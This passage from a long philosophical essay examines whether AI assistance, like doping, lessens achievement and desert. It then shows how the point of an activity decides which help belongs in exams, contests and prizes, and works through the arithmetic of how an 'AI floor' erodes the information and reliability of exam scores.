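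The defenders' best answer is that the judgement has to belong to the athlete. An athlete who decides when to attack on a climb is using a cyclist's judgement. If a doctor picks the drugs and doses, the athlete may do little more than agree. But motor racing rewards engineers as well as drivers, and its fans know this. A sport could also reward athletes together with their doctors, though it is an open question whether anyone would want it.

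### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, which a company held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, were something close to that sport. They allowed performance-enhancing drugs in swimming, weightlifting and sprinting. Winners got $250,000 per event, with a $1 million bonus for breaking a world record. *Inside the Enhanced Games* (Farrant, 2026) reports that during eight weeks of preparation, 91% of the athletes who doped used testosterone, 79% human growth hormone, 62% stimulants such as Adderall and 41% EPO.

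One athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, unofficially broke a world record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds (about 0.3%) faster than the official record that Cameron McEvoy had set in March. Gkolomeev had taken banned drugs and was wearing a banned polyurethane suit, so it's impossible to tell from his time how much either helped.

*Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (Front Office Sports, 2026) describes how three of the 42 athletes won their events and said they had taken no drugs. They were the sprinters Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong. Kerley won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds after several interruptions. Two years earlier, he had run 9.81 to win bronze at the Paris Olympics.

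This is weak evidence about what the drugs do. The athletes chose whether to take them, the fields were small, and the only evidence given that the winners were clean is their own word. But the results suggest that, even with the drugs, much still depended on the athletes. An unaided candidate would have much less chance in a written exam against rivals who submitted a strong model's answers.

Several commentators thought that the event lacked a point. Blacker (2026), in *Behind All The Narcissism And Histrionics*, called it "ostentatiously hollow". A commentary from Bangor University (2026) suggested that Olympic results have stakes because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that the athletes are competing purely on talent and training. But it also acknowledged that regular world records might have started a real debate about whether the spectacle justified the risks, so some of the disappointment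 was about slow times. According to Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, Armstrong said that eight members of the national team had asked him how to enter the next Games. The prizes were large, so their interest doesn't show that they saw nothing wrong with the contest.

The organisers dropped more than the spirit of sport, because they also allowed drugs that WADA bans partly for health reasons. Farrant quotes a sports scientist who warned of heart, kidney and liver damage. Someone who disliked the Games may have been reacting to that danger. A test of the spirit of sport alone would need a drug that worked and was known to be harmless.

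The bonus is more revealing, I think, than the audience's reaction.

A contest that drops the spirit of sport can develop its own standards, but in their first year the Games took their main standard, the world record, from the sports they wanted to replace, which ban the drugs. The organisers paid four times as much for beating a world record as for winning a race. Max Martin, the company's chief executive, told Front Office Sports that federations would be right not to recognise the Games' records, because athletes set them under "a different set of rules".

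### Is an aided achievement a smaller one?

People who call an enhanced victory hollow may be making a claim about achievement that would also apply outside sport. Philosophers usually say that an achievement consists of a process and a product, such as years of research and the resulting cure. Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed account in *Achievement* (2015). She argues that the process must be difficult and that the person must cause the product competently, which roughly means understanding well enough how their actions bring it about. Winning a lottery meets neither requirement, so it isn't an achievement on this account.

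The claim that enhancement threatens achievement has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, success with an enhancement isn't an achievement, or is one with no value of its own. On the weak reading, it is a lesser achievement, or a less valuable one.

The strong reading is hard to defend for most drugs. Acheson, the applicant who took a concentration drug before her entrance exam, still had to learn the subject and answer the questions, which is difficult enough to count as an achievement. She also knew she had taken the drug and what it was for. Her case would be different if someone had slipped it into her coffee, because she would then misunderstand part of why she succeeded. And if Bradford is right that difficulty and competence make achievements valuable, then no achievement is completely hollow.

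The weak reading is more plausible, but it would count against much more than drugs. A drug may reduce the effort that an exam takes, but so do a good tutor, a quiet bedroom and a quick mind. Anyone who thinks that drugs pose a special threat has to explain why the same loss doesn't matter in those cases. People who find one task easier can also move on to a harder one. And not every kind of effort adds value. A candidate who writes with a leaking pen works harder than her neighbour, but that doesn't make her essay a greater achievement.

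AI makes the strong reading much more plausible. A candidate who forwards an exam question to a model and submits the reply has done almost nothing difficult. She may have caused the correct answer competently, since she knows the model is reliable, but her only achievement is sending a message. The people who built the model have achieved much more. If she instead spends a week directing the model through a hard problem and rejecting its mistakes, the process is difficult again, and the result may well be her achievement, though a different one from solving the problem alone.

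### Do people deserve less if they had help?

Douglas calls the general complaint that enhanced success is less deserved the desert thesis, and he answers three arguments for it.

One argument is that enhancement is an immoral way to win. A figure skater who wins gold because he injured a rival deserves the medal less, and perhaps a skater who doped does too. But this argument works only if doping is wrong for some other reason, and a critic who has that reason doesn't need to argue about what the skater deserves.

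Another argument appeals to effort. Douglas imagines two scientists, Kerr and Lester, who make the same discovery with the same statistical software. Kerr had to work harder because she had asked a colleague to put bugs in her copy as an extra challenge. Douglas doesn't think this makes her more deserving. He suggests that readers who feel otherwise may be taking her pointless effort as evidence that she would also have worked harder if the discovery had required it. Avoiding an enhancement earns a person credit only if there was a good reason to do things the harder way.

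The last argument is that an enhanced person shares responsibility with whoever designed the enhancement. Douglas replies that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. When three people rob a shop together, each is more than a third as responsible as someone who robs a shop alone. Needing to do less doesn't always reduce responsibility either. A scientist who works in a quiet, inspiring place has an easier time, but her discoveries are still hers. She may still be fully responsible as long as she contributes more than some minimum or decides how to use the help she has.

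Douglas leaves room for exceptions, including aids that dramatically reduce what the person contributes and activities that are valuable partly because they take effort. A student who makes all the decisions while the model does all the writing is a hard case. If deciding how to use help is enough for responsibility, the essay may be fully hers. It still doesn't follow that she should win an essay prize, because, as Douglas says of athletes, who is worthy of a prize depends on what the contest was for. (Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues, whom he cites, similarly argue that an enhancement can change the activity, and with it the standard for praise.)

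### How much credit do people actually give?

Ordinary people are less forgiving than Douglas. He cites a 2015 experiment in which Nadira Faber and colleagues described someone who completed a mentally demanding task either with or without a cognition-enhancing drug. When the person had taken the drug, participants attributed the success less to them and thought it less deserved. Yet most respondents in the survey about Alex and the smart pills did not deny Alex praise, which is consistent with thinking that the success deserved less credit, but still some.

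*Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), by Brian Earp and colleagues, reports an experiment run in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore with 1,802 participants. Participants judged people who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model further trained on the person's own earlier writing, or without AI. When the result was beneficial, they generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one. This fits the idea that credit depends on how much the result reflects the person, although users of the personalised model may not have worked any harder on the text.

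In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll report four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI at work. Participants did rate employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who had help from other sources or no help. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task.

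An employer usually wants the work done and has no contest to protect, so these workplace results suggest that people treat AI use as a sign of laziness even where it defeats no purpose. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI-aided success is less deserved. They also measure impressions of a person, which differ somewhat from credit for a particular result, and they may change as AI use becomes ordinary.

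### Natural talent in exams and prizes

WADA's definition covers both natural talents and the dedicated work of perfecting them, but most exams test what a candidate knows or can do, however she acquired it. Patients want a surgeon who knows anatomy, and don't care whether she learned it easily. A licensing board would be mistaken to give extra marks for natural talent, so the genetic-lottery objection hardly applies here. The board still has a good reason to keep AI out of an anatomy exam if the surgeon will need to know anatomy without it, and this reason doesn't depend on anything like the spirit of sport.

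Natural talent matters more in a mathematics olympiad for teenagers or an admissions test that looks for promise. Olympiad organisers could adapt Murray's view almost word for word and say that their contests exist to find and develop mathematical gifts. If every contestant submits a model's proofs, the contest doesn't show anyone's gifts. But the complaint is that the model did the mathematics, and it would be just as serious if the organisers cared only about hard work.

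Intellectual prizes often honour a result. Nobody would take a prize away from Lester because her software did the statistics. In 2024 the Nobel committee for chemistry gave half of its prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein structures. In Sandel's terms, that half went to the pharmacists, which was reasonable because the committee wanted to honour the building of the program.

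The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the literature on enhancement is overwhelmingly about biological changes to bodies and brains, so applying it to AI assistance takes some care. Worries about remaking human nature are hard to apply to a tool that a student can close, but worries about who did the work apply much better and don't depend on anyone's talents being natural.

An exam board could still copy WADA and publish a list of values, such as integrity, curiosity and excellence. But the list wouldn't help it decide whether a history candidate may ask a model for the date of the Peace of Westphalia. To decide that, the board would have to say whether the exam was meant to test memory for dates or the ability to argue from them.

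## How does the point of an activity decide which help belongs in it?

The point of an activity is its purpose, without which it would no longer be worth doing or would be a different activity. For example, an exam board states the point of its history exam when it says what the exam should test. Several philosophers have tried to work out from an activity's point which kinds of help belong in it. They mostly had in mind athletes and students who take drugs to improve their performance, but little in their arguments depends on the help being a drug.

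### Playing chess for candy

The best-known example comes from the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*. He imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers 50 cents' worth of candy for playing one game a week and the same again for a win, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child tries hard to win, but as long as candy is the only reason to play, the child also has every reason to cheat, if cheating would work. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to find other reasons in chess itself, such as the analytical skill and strategic imagination it develops. A child who plays for those reasons would miss some of what they want from the game by cheating, even if they won.

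Candy is an external good of chess, as money and prestige are for adults. People can always get such goods in some other way, and what one player wins is usually lost to the others. The skill and imagination are internal goods, which people can get only by playing chess or a game very like it. One player's success in achieving them can also help everyone else. MacIntyre's example is the cricketer W. G. Grace, whose new ways of batting benefited the whole sport.

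MacIntyre finds internal goods in what he calls practices. These are complex, cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence, in which people extend their abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving. He counts chess, farming and physics as practices, but not tic-tac-toe or planting turnips.

Suppose MacIntyre now lets the child consult a chess program during the games and consults one himself. Nobody is cheating, and the child still gets candy but learns very little chess. MacIntyre's own argument is partly about dishonesty, because he thinks that practices need honesty, justice and courage, and that a willingness to cheat makes a practice pointless except as a way of getting external goods. Allowing the program removes the dishonesty but doesn't give the child any of the internal goods.

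A blog post from the University of Edinburgh, *Missing the point?* (2026), applies MacIntyre's argument to students and compares the uncritical use of generative AI with plagiarism. Students who use AI this way can miss out on goods such as disciplined inquiry and the development of judgement, even when the university allows it.

### Why an easier way can be worse

In *The Elements of Sport*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) explains why an easier way of reaching a goal can ruin a game. In his example, Smith and Jones are both travelling from A to C. The quickest route goes through B, but a rule forbids them to take it. Smith wants to hear a concert at C, so he asks Jones to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get there before Robinson does, without going through B.

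If Smith's petition succeeded, Jones and Robinson could both go through B. That would be fair to them, but they would no longer have the race they wanted. A law firm that needs a Portuguese contract in English is in Smith's position and should get the translation the fastest way it can. A contestant in a translation competition may be in Jones's position and want the contest itself.

Suits concludes that "playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." Every game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or keeping an opponent down for a count of ten. The rules prohibit the most efficient ways of reaching that goal (a boxer may not shoot his opponent), and players accept these rules because without them there would be no game. Suits calls these rules constitutive. More generally, a rule is constitutive if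 the activity would not exist without it. Traffic rules, by contrast, regulate driving, which would exist without them.

Suits thinks people accept such obstacles because games let them develop abilities that ordinary life rarely calls for. A good golf swing, for example, has no use outside golf. But not every obstacle has to stay. Players of a difficult new game often agree to relax its rules, and Suits notes that rules can be too strict as well as too loose. A program that gives a beginner an occasional hint might make chess playable for them, whereas one that chooses every move leaves them no decisions to make.

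Philosophers still argue about the details. *Rethinking the notion of prelusory goal*, for example, rejects Suits's idea that athletes start from a goal such as crossing a line, and argues that they simply want to take part in and enjoy a sporting event. The point about AI still holds on this view, because an event in which a machine makes all the moves isn't the one they wanted to take part in.

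Most exams, though, are not games in Suits's sense. A nursing college makes a student work out doses by hand because she may one day have to manage without a calculator. She doesn't accept the ban on calculators for the sake of having an exam. Suits's account therefore fits contests better than coursework, where MacIntyre's is more useful.

The ethicist Maartje Schermer uses MacIntyre's idea to explain what might be wrong with enhancement apart from cheating. In *Enhancements, easy shortcuts, and the richness of human activities* (2008), she argues that worthy achievements don't require suffering and hard work. She still worries that people who take shortcuts may lose sight of how complex their means and ends are, and so end up with a poorer activity. She concludes that we should judge enhancements by what they contribute to worthwhile activities as well as by their efficiency.

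The point of an activity can count in favour of an aid. A historian who uses software to transcribe old handwriting can get through more letters and still has to work out what they mean. If the software also interprets the letters and she only signs the result, she has given up much of what historians do.

### A procedure for deciding

In *Who Should Enhance?*, Santoni de Sio, Robichaud and Vincent (2014) turn these ideas into a procedure. They designed it for drugs such as modafinil but expected it to work, perhaps with some changes, for other kinds of enhancement too.

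They first look for the activity's point. Since most activities have both internal and external goals, they suggest imagining the activity without each in turn to see which loss makes it senseless. Hardly anyone would work as a doctor without the prospect of healing patients. Similarly, few people would go out with friends whose company they didn't enjoy, unless they had a special reason, such as hoping the friendship would improve.

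People value a goal-directed activity, such as medicine, mainly for an outcome outside the activity itself. They value a practice-oriented activity, such as an evening with friends, mainly for being done in a certain way. A new method can't defeat the point of medicine as long as patients recover, though it may still be dangerous or unfair.

If the activity is practice-oriented, the next question is whether the aid breaks a constitutive rule, which depends on how finely one describes the activity. Motor racing is the same sport as in the 1950s if described coarsely, but a different one if the description includes the cars' speed and technology. Whitehouse and colleagues' roller skater isn't running a marathon under any sensible description. A runner on a new drug still is, unless the description is detailed enough to rule out taking it.

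The final question is whether the unaided version of the activity is worth keeping. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think there is a moral case for banning an aid only if it changes the activity and the change would destroy something we have good reason to value, and that stronger opposing reasons could still outweigh this case. They doubt that doping in sport meets either condition, but think some drugs in education could meet both, for example if a course should teach students to motivate themselves and plan their work without last-minute rushes.

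If an exam tests whether students can memorise facts or do sums by hand, students should put away books, calculators and the internet, and should also do without them for at least part of their studying at home. The same reasoning applies to a history candidate who wants to ask a model for a date.

None of this depends on fairness. Santoni de Sio and colleagues give the example of a quiz in an introductory college course, where students aren't competing for anything. A student who uses an enhancer to avoid the intended work doesn't beat anyone, but still misses the point of the quiz. Making the enhancer available to everyone therefore doesn't answer their argument, since students who used it to avoid the work would still miss the point.

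The same procedure often permits enhancement. Someone who is bored with Sudoku might take a drug to see how fast she can solve the puzzles. This may change her hobby, but nothing of moral importance depends on her solving them unaided, so she should be free to choose. Surgeons and pilots should be allowed to use safe, effective enhancers because patients and passengers benefit. Others in their professions might then feel pressure to do the same. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count this against permission but don't think it decisive, because we already accept similar pressure from expensive equipment and long working hours.

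Surgeons might even have a duty to use an enhancer. Santoni de Sio and colleagues argue that people who can easily, safely and permissibly reduce the suffering of those who depend on them should do so. If a surgeon tires during a long operation and nobody can take over, she could be obliged to take a drug that reliably prevented mistakes, though they concede that the evidence for existing drugs isn't good enough. They take deep moral or religious objections seriously, but give little weight to the objection that surgeons just don't work this way, since doctors once resisted aseptic techniques too. A similar argument would apply to a radiologist who refused to use an AI system that reliably found tumours she missed.

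### What happens to praise?

The nature of an activity may also explain why people praise aided performers less. In *Why Less Praise for Enhanced Performance?* (2016), Santoni de Sio and Vincent, writing with Nadira Faber and Julian Savulescu, reject three familiar explanations: that some of the praise belongs to somebody else, that the enhanced performer isn't their authentic self, and that they cheated. They argue instead that an aid may change the activity, so we need a different standard to judge the performance. Three hours is a respectable time for running a marathon but a slow one on roller skates. A skater who takes three hours therefore gets less praise, and we don't have to assume that the rest belongs to the manufacturer of the skates.

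If every contestant in a mathematics contest has the same AI model, a score that would have been remarkable without the model becomes ordinary. If the contest leaves contestants something to add to the model's work, they could still earn praise for that contribution.

Goodman (2010), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Cheating, and Accomplishment*, distinguishes activities by whether one person's gain is another's loss, and by whether we care more about an excellent process or an excellent outcome. He is most tolerant of enhancement when people can gain without making others lose and the outcome matters more than the process. He denies that drugs make accomplishments less valuable. In his view, drug use fits established ideas of collaborative authorship, in which praise and blame shift from individual creators to what they produce.

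If a team of chemists and an AI system find a useful catalyst, everyone can welcome it without working out who deserves what share of the credit, because what people want is the catalyst. An examiner has no use for a student's essay and has to give a mark to the student, so it matters how much of the work the student did.

Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, distinguish appreciating a result from praising a person for it. They point out that we can appreciate a beautiful computer-generated picture even if there is nobody to praise for it. In their view, praise for a person depends on how strongly and freely the person commits to something valuable and on what they sacrifice for it, with effort being only one kind of sacrifice.

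They imagine two men, Jacek and Maurice, who both dislike training and both run a marathon in 2 hours and 58 minutes. Maurice took a drug that made training less of a burden. All else being equal, he deserves less praise than Jacek. But he may deserve as much if he gave up other things to train, or took the drug to help him keep his commitment. On this account, a tutor could praise a student for persisting in arguing with a model and still give her essay a low mark.

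### Four cases

Suppose the organisers of a mathematics olympiad for teenagers give every contestant the same strong AI model. The organisers don't need the solutions, which they had before the contest began. The olympiad is practice-oriented, because there would be little reason to hold it if the contestants no longer did any mathematics. A contestant who hands in the model's proof hasn't solved the problem, even on a coarse description of what they did. The unaided contest is worth keeping because it gives teenagers a reason to get good at mathematics.

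The organisers therefore have a case for a ban, even though everyone has the same model. They could also run a second contest, with problems too hard for the model alone, to see whether contestants find something new to be good at. That would be a different game, and the original could continue alongside it.

A foundation that offers $100,000 for the solution of an open problem is much more like Smith on his way to the concert. It has a reason to pay only if someone solves the problem, whether or not mathematicians enjoy the work. Santoni de Sio and colleagues class scientific research as goal-directed, and on that view the foundation should pay for a correct proof even if AI found it. Their argument for a duty to use enhancers hardly applies here, since leaving a problem unsolved harms few people.

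MacIntyre, however, counts physics, chemistry and biology as practices, and mathematics seems no different. If AI solves the open problems, mathematicians may get the theorems they wanted and lose some of what they valued in looking for them. That loss would matter, but it doesn't show that the foundation should reject the proof, because the foundation is paying for one result and isn't responsible for the whole of mathematics.

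The sponsor of a prize for a mathematical proof has to decide which result it wants. If it wants ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere, a correct proof that nobody understands will disappoint it, so it could require a clear explanation with every entry. That would serve its purpose better than a ban on AI.

A short-story prize could allow or exclude stories written by a model, depending on its purpose. MacIntyre finds two internal goods in portrait painting: the excellence of the work and the kind of life a person has as a painter. A magazine that needs stories for its summer issue may care only about the excellence of the work. It can then accept a model's stories if they are good enough, though it may have little reason to give a prize to the person who submitted them. A trust that wants to encourage new writers needs people to spend their evenings writing, and it will fail if they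 all leave the writing to a model.

Some organisers will want an excellent story and also care how the author wrote it. Hurka (2015), in *On Judged Sports*, describes a similar combination in diving and figure skating. Suits had argued that these are aesthetic performances and not games. Hurka replies that they are both, since divers aim to dive beautifully and the required somersaults make this harder. A prize for stories written without AI could work similarly, with a beautiful story as the goal and the ban as the obstacle. But judges usually can't tell from a story whether its author had help, so they would have to take the difficulty on trust, unlike diving judges, who can see the somersaults.

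An undergraduate philosophy essay is easier to classify, because the tutor sets it so that her students will work through the arguments, and she has no other need for it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Schermer on Enhancement and Cheating (Part Two)* (2011) suggests that education in most subjects values the process more than the output, which is why it seems absurd to reward a student who buys an essay online. The blog's author doubted that this was a reason to object to most enhancement drugs. A pill for memory or concentration can't do a student's critical thinking, but a language model can evaluate the argument for her.

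The tutor still doesn't have to forbid every use of AI. If a student writes an argument and the model raises an objection, she has to decide whether the objection works and how to answer it, much as she would in a seminar. If the model also writes the answer, it has done what the tutor wanted the student to do.

An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) commentary on the procedure questions the claim that enhancers undermine education by reducing effort, and calls for a more precise account of the effort that education requires. The tutor can specify that her essay requires students to find the assumptions in an argument and judge whether its conclusion follows. Formatting the bibliography also takes effort, but students learn no less philosophy if a model does it.

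### Who decides what the point is?

All four verdicts depend on identifying the activity's point correctly, and people often disagree about what it is. Santoni de Sio and colleagues admit that real activities mix internal and external goals, and they simplify by asking which is more prominent. But IEET observes that the answer may differ from person to person. Some professional athletes care mainly about winning and money, and some students care mainly about grades and jobs. For those students, the philosophy essay is goal-directed, and AI is an excellent way to reach the goal.

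The student may be wrong about what the essay is for, much as MacIntyre's child is wrong about chess and can't yet know what there is to enjoy in it. This is a reason to listen to people with experience of a practice, whom MacIntyre considers the only competent judges of its internal goods. But experienced people can also defend bad habits, as the doctors who resisted aseptic techniques did. MacIntyre also warns that institutions such as universities and chess clubs have to pursue money and status, which can corrupt the practices they support. A university might allow AI because it improves essays, or because it keeps fee-paying students happy.

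Whoever decides should probably answer to the people who bear the consequences. A foundation can largely decide for itself what it wants for its money, but a medical school should have to justify its exams to future patients as well as to its professors. When purposes conflict, organisers can sometimes separate them. For example, a department could let students use AI for a report that a local charity will read, and ask them to write their philosophy essays without it.

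Another objection is that practices change, so nobody should use their present rules to keep a new tool out. MacIntyre would agree with much of this. He says that no practice has a goal fixed for all time, and describes how European painters moved from icons of saints, which didn't have to resemble anyone, to naturalistic portraits and then to Rembrandt. IEET notes that golfers, too, once used wooden clubs and rubber-like balls that lost their shape, and now use titanium and graphite clubs and synthetic balls. Yet officials have banned some clubs with especially springy faces because they thought these would subvert the game.

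MacIntyre's definition of a practice suggests judging a tool by whether people using it extend their own powers and find new kinds of excellence, rather than by whether it is new. Philosophy students' use of models might meet this standard if the students took on harder questions and became better at answering them, but not if only their essays improved. To tell the difference, a department has to look at what the students can do as well as what they hand in.

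The last objection is that if an activity is described in enough detail, every new tool creates a new activity, so anyone who dislikes a tool can say that it breaks a constitutive rule. Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept the premise. They say that academics and students with search engines and word processors do a different kind of research and study from their predecessors thirty years earlier. But they don't conclude that universities should have banned word processors, because a change in the activity matters only if it destroys something worth keeping. Students who type may plan less before they start and have worse handwriting, but few departments thought these losses justified a ban.

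This answers the objection, but it also means that the decision about which help to allow depends mostly on the judgement about value. The division into goal-directed and practice-oriented activities matters less than it first seems, since even the foundation with the $100,000 could have good reasons to restrict how people reach its goal. An organiser could skip the classification and ask directly what people would lose by using AI and whether they should mind. Two philosophy departments might give different answers if only one thinks its graduates should be able to reconstruct Kant's arguments from memory.

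## What does a score say about a person when AI can do the task?

Suppose a philosophy department wants its graduates to be able to reconstruct Kant's arguments, and sets an essay to find out whether they can. If a student gets 72, the department may conclude that she understands Kant, is ready for the advanced seminar, and is better at philosophy than a classmate who got 65.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what people take a test's scores to mean, not of the test itself. The same essay can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. If the department lets students use AI, a 72 may show that the student can produce a decent essay with a chatbot, but not how she would cope in the seminar without one.

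Messick describes two major threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, as a driving test with only a written paper would. Scores may also depend on something outside the construct. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when good chemists who read English poorly get low marks on a chemistry paper written in difficult English. It can also make a test too easy, as when a pianist in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece.

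Submitting a model's answer is an extreme case of the sight-reading problem, because the candidate gets a high mark without using the skill. But trying to prevent this can easily create the other threat. If the philosophy department replaces its essay with a supervised multiple-choice quiz, it keeps AI out but no longer tests whether students can build a long argument.

Examiners also have to decide what counts as outside the construct, which Messick calls "a tricky and contentious issue". His example is skill in explaining mathematics, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of some broader mathematical ability. Similarly, skill with AI is irrelevant to how well someone reads Portuguese but may matter a lot to how good a translator she will be.

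### Does it matter whether anyone cheated?

Phillip Dawson, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, and three colleagues argued in 2024 that validity matters more than cheating, though universities often discuss AI in exams as a form of cheating. Dawson repeated the argument at a conference covered by Times Higher Education (2025), where he complained that cheating and AI had taken over the debate about assessment.

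The argument starts from the purpose of a degree, which is to tell employers and the public that a graduate can do certain things. If a student cheats, the university no longer knows whether she can do them, and that is the main harm. A badly worded question or an exam that a disabled student can't take properly does the same kind of harm. So cheating is one threat to validity among several, and a university that thinks only about cheating may make the others worse. Surveillance software, for example, might stop some students from copying while preventing others from showing what they know.

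One view is that if students can pass an exam with AI when they weren't supposed to use it, the fault lies mainly in the exam. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, quotes Dawson and his colleagues as saying that the challenge is "not one of student morality but one of assessment design". Northeastern University's briefing for university teachers, *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World*, also treats AI as primarily a measurement problem and only secondarily a moral one.

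The argument applies equally to AI that everyone may use, since permission gets rid of the cheating but doesn't make the marks any more informative. (A ban that nobody can enforce may be worse still, because examiners will interpret the marks as if students had obeyed it.)

Validity doesn't cover everything wrong with cheating, though. A student who copies an answer she could easily have written herself gets an accurate mark, but she has still deceived her examiner. Dawson and his colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that validity matters more than cheating.

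### The AI floor

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) work out how much an exam loses if candidates can fall back on AI. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of how well people use AI, so they have a financial interest in the subject. Their simulations use their own unpublished questions, but anyone can check the mathematics.

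Take a question that candidates either pass or fail. Let *F* be the chance that a candidate of a given ability has the skill that the question should test. Candidates with the skill pass. Those without it send in the AI's answer, which passes with probability *c*. Peh and colleagues call *c* the AI floor, because even a candidate with no skill at all passes that often. The overall chance of passing, *P*, is

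*P* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*c* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

Test designers have used this formula since the 1960s for multiple-choice questions, where candidates who don't know the answer can guess. With four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. The number of options limits how often a guess succeeds, but the AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose 100 candidates answer a question and half of them have the skill it tests. If the floor is 0.5, the 50 skilled candidates pass, along with 25 of the others, so a third of those who pass lack the skill. If the floor is 0.9, 95 candidates pass and 45 of them lack the skill. The examiner can still be sure that the five who fail lack it, but can say very little about anyone else.

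Statisticians measure this loss with a quantity called information, which reflects how precisely an answer locates a candidate's ability. For a pass-or-fail question, it is the square of the slope of *P* (how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability) divided by *P*(1 − *P*), which measures how much luck affects the result. A floor makes the slope shallower by a factor of 1 − *c*, so the top of the fraction shrinks by (1 − *c*)². On the bottom, *F*(1 − *F*) becomes *P*(1 − *P*), and 1 − *P* equals (1 − *c*)(1 − *F*). After cancelling, the share of the original information that survives is

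(1 − *c*)*F* / *P*.

A question's difficulty is the level of ability at which a candidate has an even chance of having the skill, so *F* = ½ and *P* = (1 + *c*)/2. At that level, the share of information that remains is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). Information from separate questions adds up, so an examiner can make up for the loss by asking more questions.

| AI floor | Candidates who pass, out of 100 | Of these, candidates without the skill | Information kept | Questions needed to replace one |
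|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 10 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 45 | 5% | 19 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0% | No number is enough |

A 40-question exam would need 120 questions to stay as precise with a floor of 0.5, and 760 with a floor of 0.9. At two minutes a question, the 760-question version would take more than 25 hours.

The loss is greater for weaker candidates. With a floor of 0.5, a question keeps 47% of its information about someone who has a 90% chance of having the skill, but only 9% about someone who has a 10% chance. An exam with this floor is therefore particularly bad at distinguishing people who know a little from people who know nothing.

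The formula simplifies how real candidates behave. Some edit the AI's answer, and some who have the skill will use AI anyway because it is quicker. If all the skilled candidates did that, everyone would pass with probability *c* and the question would give no information about skill. By ignoring this, the formula overstates how much the question reveals.

A model's average score can be misleading too. Suppose a model passes half of the questions in a 40-question exam. If it has an even chance on every question, the exam keeps a third of its information about the candidates. If it always solves the same 20 questions and always fails the other 20, the exam keeps half, because the questions the model fails are as informative as before. An examiner should therefore try a model on each question separately.

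She should also try each question many times, because the same model can give different answers. Peh and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question five times out of five, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the floor is below 0.45. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1, she needs 29 failures in a row. She also has to try every easy way of using the model, such as pasting in the question piece by piece, since candidates will find whichever works best. She has to repeat these tests when a new model comes out.

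### What happens to marks out of 100?

Many exams give marks rather than a pass or a fail. Test theory usually treats each mark as the sum of a candidate's real level and some luck. Reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between candidates.

Suppose that in a mathematics exam without AI, the candidates' real levels have a standard deviation of 10 marks and luck has a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so the reliability is 100/125, or 0.80. Now everyone gets an AI model that helps weaker candidates most and cuts the standard deviation of real levels by 70%, to 3. The variance of real levels falls to 9, and if luck stays the same, the reliability falls to 9/34, or 0.26. Luck now accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance in marks, and the exam would have to be about eleven times as long to get back to 0.80.

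Narrower gaps between marks aren't harmful in themselves. If the model had also reduced the effect of luck to 30% of its former size, the reliability would still be 0.80, and the examiners could rescale the marks to restore the gaps. A model that only caught careless slips might improve the exam. If it cut the variance due to luck from 25 to 10 and left real differences unchanged, the reliability would rise to 0.91.

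*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) compares an AI's marks with those of 128 students across a first-year mathematics curriculum, and suggests how far the spread of scores could shrink if candidates left everything to the model. The averages were nearly the same, at 71.1 for the AI and 69.1 for the students, but the estimated standard deviation was 1.5 for the AI and 15.1 for the students. Much of this difference arises because a student who does well on one question tends to do well on others, whereas the AI's answers were independent of each other, so the random variation in its marks mostly averaged out. If all the students had submitted the AI's answers unread, chance would have decided who came top.

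High reliability doesn't guarantee that an exam measures the right thing. Suppose some candidates in the mathematics exam are much better at using chatbots than others, which adds a variance of 60 to the 9 from mathematical ability and the 25 from luck. The reliability is now 69/94, or 0.73, which looks respectable, and a second exam with the same chatbot would produce a similar ranking. But mathematical ability accounts for less than 10% of the variance in marks. Messick warns about this kind of variance, which is reliable but belongs to some other construct.

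### When does the ranking survive?

A scholarship committee may not care about the marks themselves as long as the best candidates come first. If everyone uses AI, the expected order stays the same as long as each candidate's expected mark depends only on their ability without AI and rises with that ability. The model that brought Ana, Ben and Chloe closer together met this condition, though it made a weaker candidate more likely to outscore a stronger one.

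The AI floor meets the condition about ability as long as it is below 1 and the same for everyone, because *P* then always rises with *F*. The expected order can reverse if some candidates have better models. For example, a candidate with a 50% chance of having the skill and a floor of 0.5 passes 75% of the time, while a weaker candidate with a 30% chance but a better model, with a floor of 0.9, passes 93% of the time.

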